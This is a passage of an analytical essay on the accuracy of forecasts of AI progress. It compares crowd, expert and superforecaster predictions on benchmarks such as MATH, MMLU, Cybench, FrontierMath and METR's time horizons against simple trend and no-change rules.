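Expecting a slowdown made Steinhardt's MATH forecast more accurate and his MMLU forecast less accurate. He had a sensible reason to treat the two benchmarks differently, since MATH had just had one enormous jump while MMLU had risen more steadily. But he still lowered the MATH forecast too little and the MMLU forecast too much.

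The MMLU trend also depended on the period used to measure it. Steinhardt listed rises of 7.5 points over the latest 3 months, 11.1 over 14 months and 16.1 over 17 months. Extending these rates for a year from 67.5% gives about 97%, 77% and 79%. His rate of 1.2 points a month matches the whole period from GPT-3 to Chinchilla. It turned out to be the best of the four choices, but the data could not have shown that in advance.

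In 2023, Steinhardt checked whether he had been right about MATH for the right reasons. The new record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics. He guessed that about 8 points of the gain came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, 5 from a larger model, 4 from a better balance of model size and data, and 2 from more data. He subtracted a point because the model had less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. He had foreseen most of these factors, but had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data and that a new model can be worse in some respects.

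The question's rules mattered just as much. The improvement he had ranked first, a better way of choosing among answers, appeared in the same OpenAI paper and added about 10 points, but it did not count because the researchers had trained it on data the rules excluded. With that method included, the score would have been around 80%, above his median of 73%.

Within weeks, another team reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Commenters disagreed about whether the result was eligible. One pointed out that the people who set the human scores had worked without calculators, and that a ruling from early 2022 had excluded calculators. Steinhardt, who was both a forecaster and the judge, had counted calculators as a possible source of progress and had given a 50% chance that someone would try one if a company worked on mathematics at all.

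### Crowds and experts

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd first and himself a close second, though the two were not independent because he had moved his MATH forecast towards the crowd's. He ranked Hypermind last, below the AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) who had predicted the same benchmarks in a separate 2022 tournament. The ranking of those two groups was provisional because their questions were about 2024 and 2030.

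Hypermind did reasonably well on MATH, where its distribution was narrow and contained the outcome. On MMLU, the outcome again fell far outside its distribution. Its median for MMLU was lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt had calculated for a combination of two existing models and published about a month before Hypermind's forecasts closed. The forecasters either missed this calculation or didn't believe it.

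The participant who remembered the plotted scores suspected that these scores had anchored uninformed forecasters too low. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU is consistent with this, since it was only 5 points above the latest score and the actual rise was 19. But Metaculus users had read the same score in their question and forecast much higher, so seeing the latest score can't be the whole explanation, unless the warning next to it on Metaculus counteracted the anchor. The participant also wondered whether Hypermind's figures included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated, which would have lowered the figures.

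The original crowd's long-run view of MATH was more reasonable than its first miss suggests. Its medians for 2022 to 2025 were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, which means the odds of a correct answer would roughly double each year. The odds actually grew 14-fold by June 2022 and 2.3-fold in the following year. The forecasters had the ordinary pace about right, but they missed the initial jump, which left every later forecast far too low. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a separate Metaculus question, resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025, six months before the date for which the crowd had predicted 52%.

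### Whether AI forecasts are usually too low

Two rounds of forecasts on a few benchmarks cannot establish that people underestimate AI progress. In the discussion of Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), a commenter warned against reading too much into the MATH and MMLU results, because an earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts had found weak signs that forecasters overestimated progress.

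A larger set of questions was already running. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, and it also paid Hypermind $121,124 to collaborate on the tournament. The questions covered computing hardware, benchmark scores, research output and economic indicators. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) announced prizes and said some questions, usually those with horizons of more than two years, would resolve only after the prizes had been paid.

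Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023. For each, he found the percentile of the crowd's forecast distribution at which the outcome fell. These percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the crowd has no bias, and cluster near 100 if it expects too little progress.

Prieto found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions, but pooling them hid errors in opposite directions. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, by an amount that could easily be chance.

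Some of the overestimates may have little to do with AI. The computing questions included the total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Prieto also points out that the number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth. The benchmark result is more relevant here and agrees with Steinhardt's first round. Unlucky timing doesn't explain it, since Prieto found no large miss that resembled a record set the day before the deadline.

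The forecasts were not very informative either. On a logarithmic score that gives zero for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, the crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Accuracy was no better on questions with shorter horizons or more forecasters. Prieto compared the forecasts only with outcomes, so his results show a bias but not whether a trend line would have avoided it.

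Prieto's results suggest raising a crowd's benchmark forecasts somewhat, but the right adjustment depends on the crowd and the benchmark. Raising Hypermind's forecasts would have made them more accurate on MMLU in both rounds and less accurate on adversarial CIFAR-10. The Metaculus users of 2022 had already read that the previous crowd's forecasts were too low, and their median forecast on MATH was 4 points too high.

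## The 2022 existential risk tournament, scored against two simple rules

Prieto's analysis left open whether a trend line would have been more accurate than the Metaculus crowd. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament helps answer this, because its organisers later compared participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the trend. The questions ranged from nuclear weapons to AI benchmarks, and the typical participant was not more accurate than either rule.

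### Five months of forecasting and debate

Psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, and his team advertised the tournament in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022). They wanted superforecasters and subject experts to change each other's minds about threats from AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war by explaining their forecasts. Between June and October, 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters.

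Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They could revise their forecasts until October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side in the debate materially changed the other's views, despite rewards for good arguments. The format may be part of the reason. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details of the question by the time it came. They had about a dozen teammates,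 most with anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The participants were not adjusting a baseline. The institute used the two rules to score the forecasts, and its accounts of the tournament don't mention showing participants either rule's predictions. Participants did see other people's forecasts on at least one question, human extinction from AI, where the documentation listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant suspected that people had anchored on the highest figures, around 10%, and that they didn't want to seem more extreme.

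For the benchmark questions, anyone could look up past scores and work out a trend in a few minutes. Steinhardt published his trend calculations for MATH and MMLU while the tournament was running.

### Accuracy on 38 questions

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. (The total is presumably that high because the institute counts each date in a question separately.) The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

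The institute measured differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which describe how much accuracy varied between people. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which the institute equates with the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles, as on a bell curve. Superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. The largest gap between any two groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and could easily be due to chance.

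These units show how a forecaster ranks among other people. They don't show how many points a forecast of a benchmark score missed by.

Individual forecasters failed to beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant to about the 84th percentile. Part of that gain probably came from the median largely ignoring careless answers. Participants remembered seeing some very strange ones, including a higher probability that an event would happen by 2030 than by 2050.

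The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no such evidence that it beat the trend rule. With only 38 questions, several of them on closely related subjects, a modest advantage in either direction would be hard to detect, so this result doesn't mean that the trend rule beat the median.

The summary doesn't give the size of the gaps between people and the rules or explain how the institute fitted its trends. The fitting method could matter a great deal, as it did for the benchmark that rose from 5% to 15%.

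### Why simple rules did well

The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Both kinds of question favour a mechanical rule. On the unlikely events, the rule can outscore people even when their probabilities are better.

Suppose ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. A forecaster gives each of them exactly 3%, while a no-change rule gives each of them zero. If the score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the forecaster's expected error per question is

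0.03 × 0.97² + 0.97 × 0.03² = 0.0291,

and the rule's is 0.03. The forecaster is slightly better on average. But there is a 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, chance that none of the ten events happens, and then the rule has a perfect score and wins. So when a forecaster loses to a no-change rule over a few quiet years, that is weak evidence against their judgment of rare events.

The climate questions are a fairer test, because people expected changes that mostly didn't happen. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, so a forecast of zero would have been far more accurate than either.

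In both cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters and were further from the truth. The experts also expected faster progress in AI, and there it made them more accurate. The AI experts may have known more about their subject than the climate experts did about theirs. Or specialists in a technology may tend to expect fast progress in it, in which case the AI experts were more accurate partly because AI happened to advance quickly.

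### The probabilities on four AI outcomes

Three of the resolved AI questions were about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long texts. Participants also forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome. For the benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

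| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts rated each outcome two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. This fits the finding in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* that AI experts generally expected AI to reach capability milestones somewhat sooner than other participants did.

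Read this way, the experts' benchmark forecasts were low but reasonable. The MATH and MMLU results fell in roughly the top quarter of the experts' distribution, and the QuALITY result was close to the middle. The superforecasters did worse, but their MATH and MMLU forecasts compare well with those of the 2021 Hypermind crowd. That crowd's 90% intervals missed both results after only ten months.

If the superforecasters had been well calibrated and the four outcomes independent, the chance of all four landing in the top 20.1% of their distributions would have been about 1 in 600. For the experts, the chance of all four landing in the top 43.5% would have been about 1 in 28. But the outcomes were far from independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all of them. The four results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, and the table alone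 can't show that superforecasters always underestimate AI progress.

Suspicion of hype may explain the low forecasts. One superforecaster recalled that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Past hype is a sensible starting point for someone who knows little about a field, but the benchmark scores were better evidence, and they had already risen sharply by the time the tournament closed.

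### What a trend would have predicted for MATH

The institute's summary gives the rules' accuracy only across all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that extrapolating a trend would have beaten people on AI benchmarks. The no-change rule's good overall record certainly didn't come from those benchmarks. On MMLU, for instance, the rule's forecast would have been almost 19 points too low within a year.

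For MATH, the answer depends heavily on when the analyst fits the trend. Minerva set its record on June 30, 2022, in the first weeks of the tournament. The table shows the record extrapolated to the end of 2024 using data from just before and just after that date.

| Rule | Fitted in early June 2022 | Fitted in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | about 7% | 50% |
| Straight line | about 7% | over 100% |
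| Log-odds line | about 7% | 99% |

In early June 2022, the record had not changed since March 2021, so every rule gave the same forecast. By July, the odds of a correct answer had grown 13.7-fold in 16 months. Growth at that rate for another 30 months would bring the score to 99% at the end of 2024. The actual record then was 94.8% under the rules of Barnett's Metaculus question.

A straight-line trend fitted in July and capped at 100% would have missed by about 5 points. The superforecasters thought a score that high very unlikely, so the trend would probably have been more accurate than they were. A trend fitted a month earlier would have missed by 88 points. Participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October, so a fair comparison would give the rule the same data they had.

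The July trend looks good here partly because the deadline was distant. The same straight line was much too high for June 2023, but by the end of 2024 the exact slope hardly mattered, because the line reaches 99% even with Steinhardt's allowance for a slowdown. His straight-line trend for MMLU also reaches 100% before the end of 2024. Once a benchmark is rising fast, a forecast for two or three years ahead is mainly a judgment about whether progress will nearly stop, and the superforecasters seem to have given that possibility too much weight.

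Extending past scores gives no obvious forecast for the Olympiad question, which asked for a year.

### Discounting the growth in training costs

The participants also forecast how much developers would spend on the most expensive training run. Spending is an input to AI progress rather than a benchmark score, but these forecasts show how the participants predicted a fast-growing quantity.

*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimated spending growth at 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' forecasts implied 6% to 11%, and the experts' implied 6% to 20%. Over six years, growth of 34% a year multiplies spending by almost 6, while growth of 11% does not quite double it.

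Both groups expected the most expensive run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

Participants who forecast low costs argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that current growth could not last much longer, and that better algorithms and cheaper computing would offset the increase in model size. The first argument amounts to a no-change forecast. The others are reasons to forecast slower growth than the trend implies, and they could have been right. But cheaper computing may also lead developers to train larger models instead of spending less, so it is a weak reason to expect costs to level off.

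The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably cost about $60 million, so their forecast was too low before 2024 began. The experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters but lowered them after the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. The discussion seems to have made the experts less accurate on this question.

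## The AI Digest survey of 2025 benchmark scores

Many of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament suspected that AI was overhyped. Respondents to AI Digest's survey two years later mostly expected very fast progress, but still underestimated it on some benchmarks. AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey asked for predictions of the best score on each of five benchmarks by December 31, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025.

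The organisers recruited mainly through social media and their newsletter. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the results, 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

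Two of the five benchmarks test programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning tasks. RE-Bench uses a scale rather than percentages. The code a model starts from scores 0, a strong reference solution scores 1, and a better solution scores above 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days.

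### What respondents saw

Each question came with background on the benchmark and its best scores at the end of 2024. For Cybench, the organisers gave the record as 35%. For OSWorld, they listed 12.24% in April 2024, a more recent 22% and the record of 24.5%. For RE-Bench, they listed scores of 0.39, 0.60 and 0.61, without dates. Respondents also saw human scores, such as 72.4% for computer science students on OSWorld.

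The question texts, which Binksmith and colleagues reproduce, gave respondents a no-change forecast and, for some questions, a short history. They included no fitted trend line, so although some respondents extrapolated for themselves, none were adjusting a trend baseline.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
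| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | no new score | 62% | 82% | −20 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no new score | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |

The third column gives the starting scores that Epoch AI lists for the period after OpenAI announced its o3 model, partway through the survey.

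The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks. It was far too low on Cybench, too low on OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench Verified. This record is much better than the Hypermind crowd's in 2022.

The outcomes are only approximate. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld result of 66.3%, which was later corrected to 72.6%. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the version in use by December differed from the one respondents had made predictions about.

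Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and between 127 and 149 people gave a valid one for each benchmark. The share of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified and averaged 81%. That average is very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters, but everyone forecast the same five outcomes, so it is much weaker evidence of good calibration than several hundred intervals for different outcomes would be.

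Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the survey's measure. The others did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

### Forecasts before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. Eli Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that 138 of the forecasters on the final leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it. Comparing the two groups shows roughly how people used a major piece of new information. The comparison is only rough because respondents were not randomly assigned to the groups and the organisers updated some of the printed scores while the survey was open.

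FrontierMath gives the clearest result. The record was 2% until OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, which the organisers entered as 24% after allowing for its cost. The eventual outcome was 40.7%. Epoch AI puts the median forecast before the announcement "around 30%" below the outcome and the median after it around 10% above. These must be percentage points, since Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score had already exceeded the earlier median. The median therefore rose from about 11% to about 51%.

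If the earlier median is treated as a baseline, the later respondents adjusted it by 40 points when 30 were needed. That gives a *k* of 0.75, so the adjustment helped but was too large, like many of those McNees studied. However, one benchmark is not enough to establish a pattern.

The overall FrontierMath median of 40% therefore makes the respondents look more accurate than they were. It combines a smaller group whose median was 30 points too low with a larger group whose median was 10 points too high, and the two errors nearly cancelled. If the survey had closed the day before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would have been its least accurate.

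OpenAI reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, shortly after the record had risen from 55% to 62%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score because, by their account, it took the best of five attempts at each problem. A working programmer can't check five attempts against the hidden tests and keep the one that passes. Binksmith and colleagues did allow repeated attempts on RE-Bench, where the human participants could also see their scores as they worked, according to Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*.

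The announcement was less directly informative about the other three benchmarks. Forecasts for RE-Bench were generally higher after it, but nobody had published an o3 score on Cybench or OSWorld, so respondents had to judge how far progress in mathematics and programming would carry over. The news was more relevant to Cybench than it might have seemed, as o3 later scored 58% on OpenAI's own set of professional hacking tasks, compared with 23% for its predecessor, o1.

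The leaderboard suggests that the extra information helped overall. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ranked 41st, and 8th among those who answered before the o3 announcement. So only 7 of the 40 people ahead of him had answered before it, when about 13 would be expected if timing made no difference. A gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the leaderboard also covers questions that aren't about benchmarks, and the later respondents had a few more weeks of other news.

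### The reasons respondents gave

Epoch AI suggests two causes for the 20-point miss on Cybench, based on the explanations a few dozen people gave for their forecasts. Some respondents did not extrapolate from past scores and said only that the tasks seemed very hard, which is difficult to translate into a percentage. Others expected companies to avoid publicizing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

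The second argument is the kind of reason that could justify moving away from a trend, since past scores are little help in predicting whether companies will keep publishing. But it was wrong, because Anthropic itself reported the winning result, for Claude Opus 4.5. Some people had expected much higher scores from the start. The call for participants, *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)*, said it was plausible that AI would saturate the hacking benchmark before OpenAI's board agreed to raise its official rating of the risk.

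Respondents had several good arguments for fast progress on SWE-bench Verified. Reasoning models suited the tasks, and companies were training models specifically to do well on it. Some respondents also argued that scores usually rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve, and they forecast a score near 90%.

Epoch AI finds all these arguments broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped at 80.9%. Faulty questions probably account for only 5% to 10% of the benchmark. But the many models Epoch AI had run had solved 87% of the problems between them. To score 87%, any one of those models would have had to solve every problem that the others had solved. A model could therefore reach the median forecast of 88% only if it failed very few of the problems that others had solved.

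*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, made a similar mistake. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, according to Lifland's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The S-curve argument would have improved the Cybench forecasts but made the SWE-bench forecasts worse, so it is hard to give a rule for when to trust it. One difference is that SWE-bench Verified was already near the top of its curve, where the forecast depends mostly on the ceiling, while Cybench was still well below the middle.

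Forecasts for OSWorld varied widely because people disagreed about what kind of task it was. Those who saw an engineering problem expected money and effort to solve it, while those who thought it required understanding images expected slower progress because language models struggled with images. Epoch AI considers the second view overstated, since a model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, but few people knew that at the time.

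Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximums that the survey's background material gave for the seven tasks. They may have disagreed with the estimates, but their explanations suggest that they hadn't considered a maximum. Respondents with forecasts in the middle of the range relied more on past rates of improvement, although they seem to have used different data and arrived at different rates.

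In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst expected a FrontierMath score clearly above 50%. The argument was reasonable, but the forecast was also wrong. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a model that could solve the first two groups would score 75%. In practice, the difficulty levels did not separate the problems that AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because models could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

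### Starting figures that were out of date or not comparable

Several respondents started from misleading baseline scores. The organisers told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured o1 at 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from 55% in their explanations and others from o3's 72%, although the valid record was 62% by the end of December.

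The FrontierMath figure was o3's score as measured by OpenAI, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower results. The highest score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was about 18.7%.

On Cybench, going from 35% to 62% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3.03. If respondents had applied the same growth in odds during 2025 to a better starting score of 45%, they would have forecast 71% instead of 62%.

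| Question | Starting figure | Better figure | Median forecast | Same growth from the better figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | about 51% | 43% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $21.8 billion | $30.4 billion |

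The correction brings every forecast closer to the outcome. It probably overstates the effect on SWE-bench Verified, where many respondents had not started from 71.7%. Nobody could have used the 18.7% for FrontierMath, because Epoch AI had not yet tested o3. Still, part of what looks like poor judgment about progress seems to have come from the starting figures. Checking the latest score and how it was measured is much easier than predicting next year's models.

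The revenue question, in the last row, asked for the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The figures shown to respondents added up to $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's $3.6 billion dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the actual total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the total they saw by the growth they expected, the outdated figure explains about 40% of their error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

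Respondents had better data for revenue than for any of the benchmarks, because the survey printed a dated history. OpenAI's revenue had gone from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. December 2025 was another sixteen months away, so the same growth gives

3.6 × 2.25² ≈ $18.2 billion

for OpenAI alone. Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and extending that adds another $6.3 billion. The total is about $25 billion, which is still too low but much closer than the median forecast.

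The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the printed total, which matches the annual growth factor in OpenAI's printed history. Respondents seem to have estimated the growth rate about right from that history, but applied twelve months of growth to a figure that needed sixteen. The medians alone can't establish this, and the survey also quoted OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which may have acted as an anchor.

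### What a trend would have predicted

The trend forecasts below are original calculations, made afterwards from scores published before the survey closed. No respondent saw them.

With only two scores for a benchmark, the log-odds forecast is

latest odds × (latest odds / first odds)^(time ahead / time between scores).

OSWorld's first score was 12.24%, or odds of 0.139, and its second was 24.5%, or odds of 0.325, so the odds had grown by a factor of 2.33. If the second score dates from late October 2024, this growth took 196 days, and 433 days remained until the end of 2025. At the same growth rate, the forecast is odds of 2.10, or a score of 68%.

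But a forecaster answering on January 20 could also see that nearly three months had passed without a new record. Counting those months lowers the estimated growth rate, as it did for MMLU in 2021. The same factor of 2.33 is then spread over 284 days, and with 345 days to go, the forecast falls to 48%.

The table repeats this for Cybench, using o1's 45%, and for RE-Bench, using the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that METR had tested under the same conditions. Each score is dated to its model's release. The ceiling for RE-Bench is 1.82, the average of the survey's estimated maximums.

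| Benchmark | Scores used | Trend between the two scores | Trend up to the survey's close | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 12.24%, 24.5% | 68% | 48% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35%, 45% | 97% | 80% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.39, 0.61 | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The choice of window changes the forecast by 17 to 20 points on the two percentage benchmarks, and no window is best on every benchmark. The faster trend was closest on OSWorld but much too high on RE-Bench, while the slower trend was closest on Cybench but off by 25 points on OSWorld. The median forecast fell between the two trends on OSWorld and RE-Bench, and was more accurate than either on RE-Bench.

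Cybench is the exception, because both trends were closer to the outcome than the median was. That supports Epoch AI's view that respondents should have extrapolated. However, anyone relying on the survey page had only one score and would have needed to look up another to calculate a trend. A slope measured over six weeks between two different companies' models is also a weak basis for extrapolation.

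Respondents did not show the usual bias towards straight-line forecasts, at least on OSWorld. Their median forecast was 60%, while extending the two scores in a straight line gives 52% or 39%, depending on the window.

For the other two benchmarks, the available scores were too close together in time to give a sensible trend. SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024. A log-odds line with that slope reaches 98% a year later, which is above any realistic ceiling. The odds grew during 2025 at little more than a quarter of December's pace.

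FrontierMath followed the same pattern as Minerva on MATH. Before o3, every rule would have predicted about 2%. Afterwards, any log-odds line through 2% and 24% reaches almost 100%, even if the rise is spread over two months. Cutting the pace to a tenth still gives 62%, more than 20 points too high. The respondents' forecasts were more accurate than the trend both before and after the announcement. The early group missed by 30 points, but a no-change forecast would have missed by 39.

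### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, the grantmaker who had forecast training costs in 2023, registered her answers on December 13, 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She finished third on the leaderboard. In a January 2026 review of her predictions, she concluded that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and far too pessimistic about revenue.

She expected more progress than there was on nearly all the benchmarks. The main exception was FrontierMath, which she attributes to o3. She could still finish third because the rankings depend on how other forecasters did. Lifland reports that three of the AI Futures Project's staff also overestimated progress and placed in the top 41. Jonas Vollmer's worst question relative to other forecasters was SWE-bench Verified, and for Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen it was RE-Bench.

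Cotra's revenue forecast was $17 billion, almost the same as the crowd's. At first she blamed her misreading of the question as asking for total revenue for the year, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realised that she had multiplied the figure printed in the survey by a growth factor, so the misreading could not have affected her answer. The crowd's forecast only suggests that forecasters started from the printed figure, whereas Cotra reported doing so herself.

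The direction of her errors in 2025 did not last. Within about two months of registering her 2026 forecasts, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that those for software engineering were already much too conservative. Lowering her next benchmark forecasts in response to her 2025 experience, as she might have done, would therefore have been risky.

### The 2026 round

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a second survey in January 2026 and closed it on January 25. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps its users. Its questions resolve based on the situation at the end of December 2026.

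Manifold, a play-money prediction market site, hosts markets that copy several of the questions. The traders' odds give some idea of what people expected at one point during the year, though they are not the survey respondents' forecasts. OpenAI-Proof Q&A is a benchmark built from research and engineering problems, and the odds in *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* implied a median just under 40%. The question has no answer if nobody publishes a result in 2026. In *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, the median was about −14, meaning that the share of Americans who see mainly drawbacks would be 14 percentage points higher than the share who see mainly benefits.

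Another question asks forecasters to predict the slope of a trend rather than a score. The Manifold market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies this question, and a comment there explains the calculation. Whenever a model sets a new record, the organisers take all the record-setting models of the previous twelve months and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. The market's odds implied a median doubling time of about 3.9 months.

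Fixing the method in advance prevents one kind of disagreement, but the answer still depends on which models fall inside the twelve months. One trader pointed out that METR had revised its late-2025 measurements upwards, which raises the starting point and makes growth during 2026 look slower. Another was confused that a forecast of 19 to 24 hours for the end of the year did not settle the question. The fitted line also depends on when the rise happens, so a steady rise to 20 hours produces a different line from a sudden jump in December.

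## Forecasts built on METR's time-horizon trend

Since March 2025, METR has published a fitted trend for its time horizons and the doubling time it implies. People forecasting later horizons can start from that trend and decide whether to depart from it. Their position is the closest to that of a planner who can see the software's baseline forecast, because the questions in the earlier contests and surveys included no fitted line.

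### How METR gets from tasks to a doubling time

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

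Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one.

METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. For 12 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons. The steady exponential growth is therefore a finding about the models rather than a product of the method.

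The slope of METR's trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. If METR's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line but doesn't change its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

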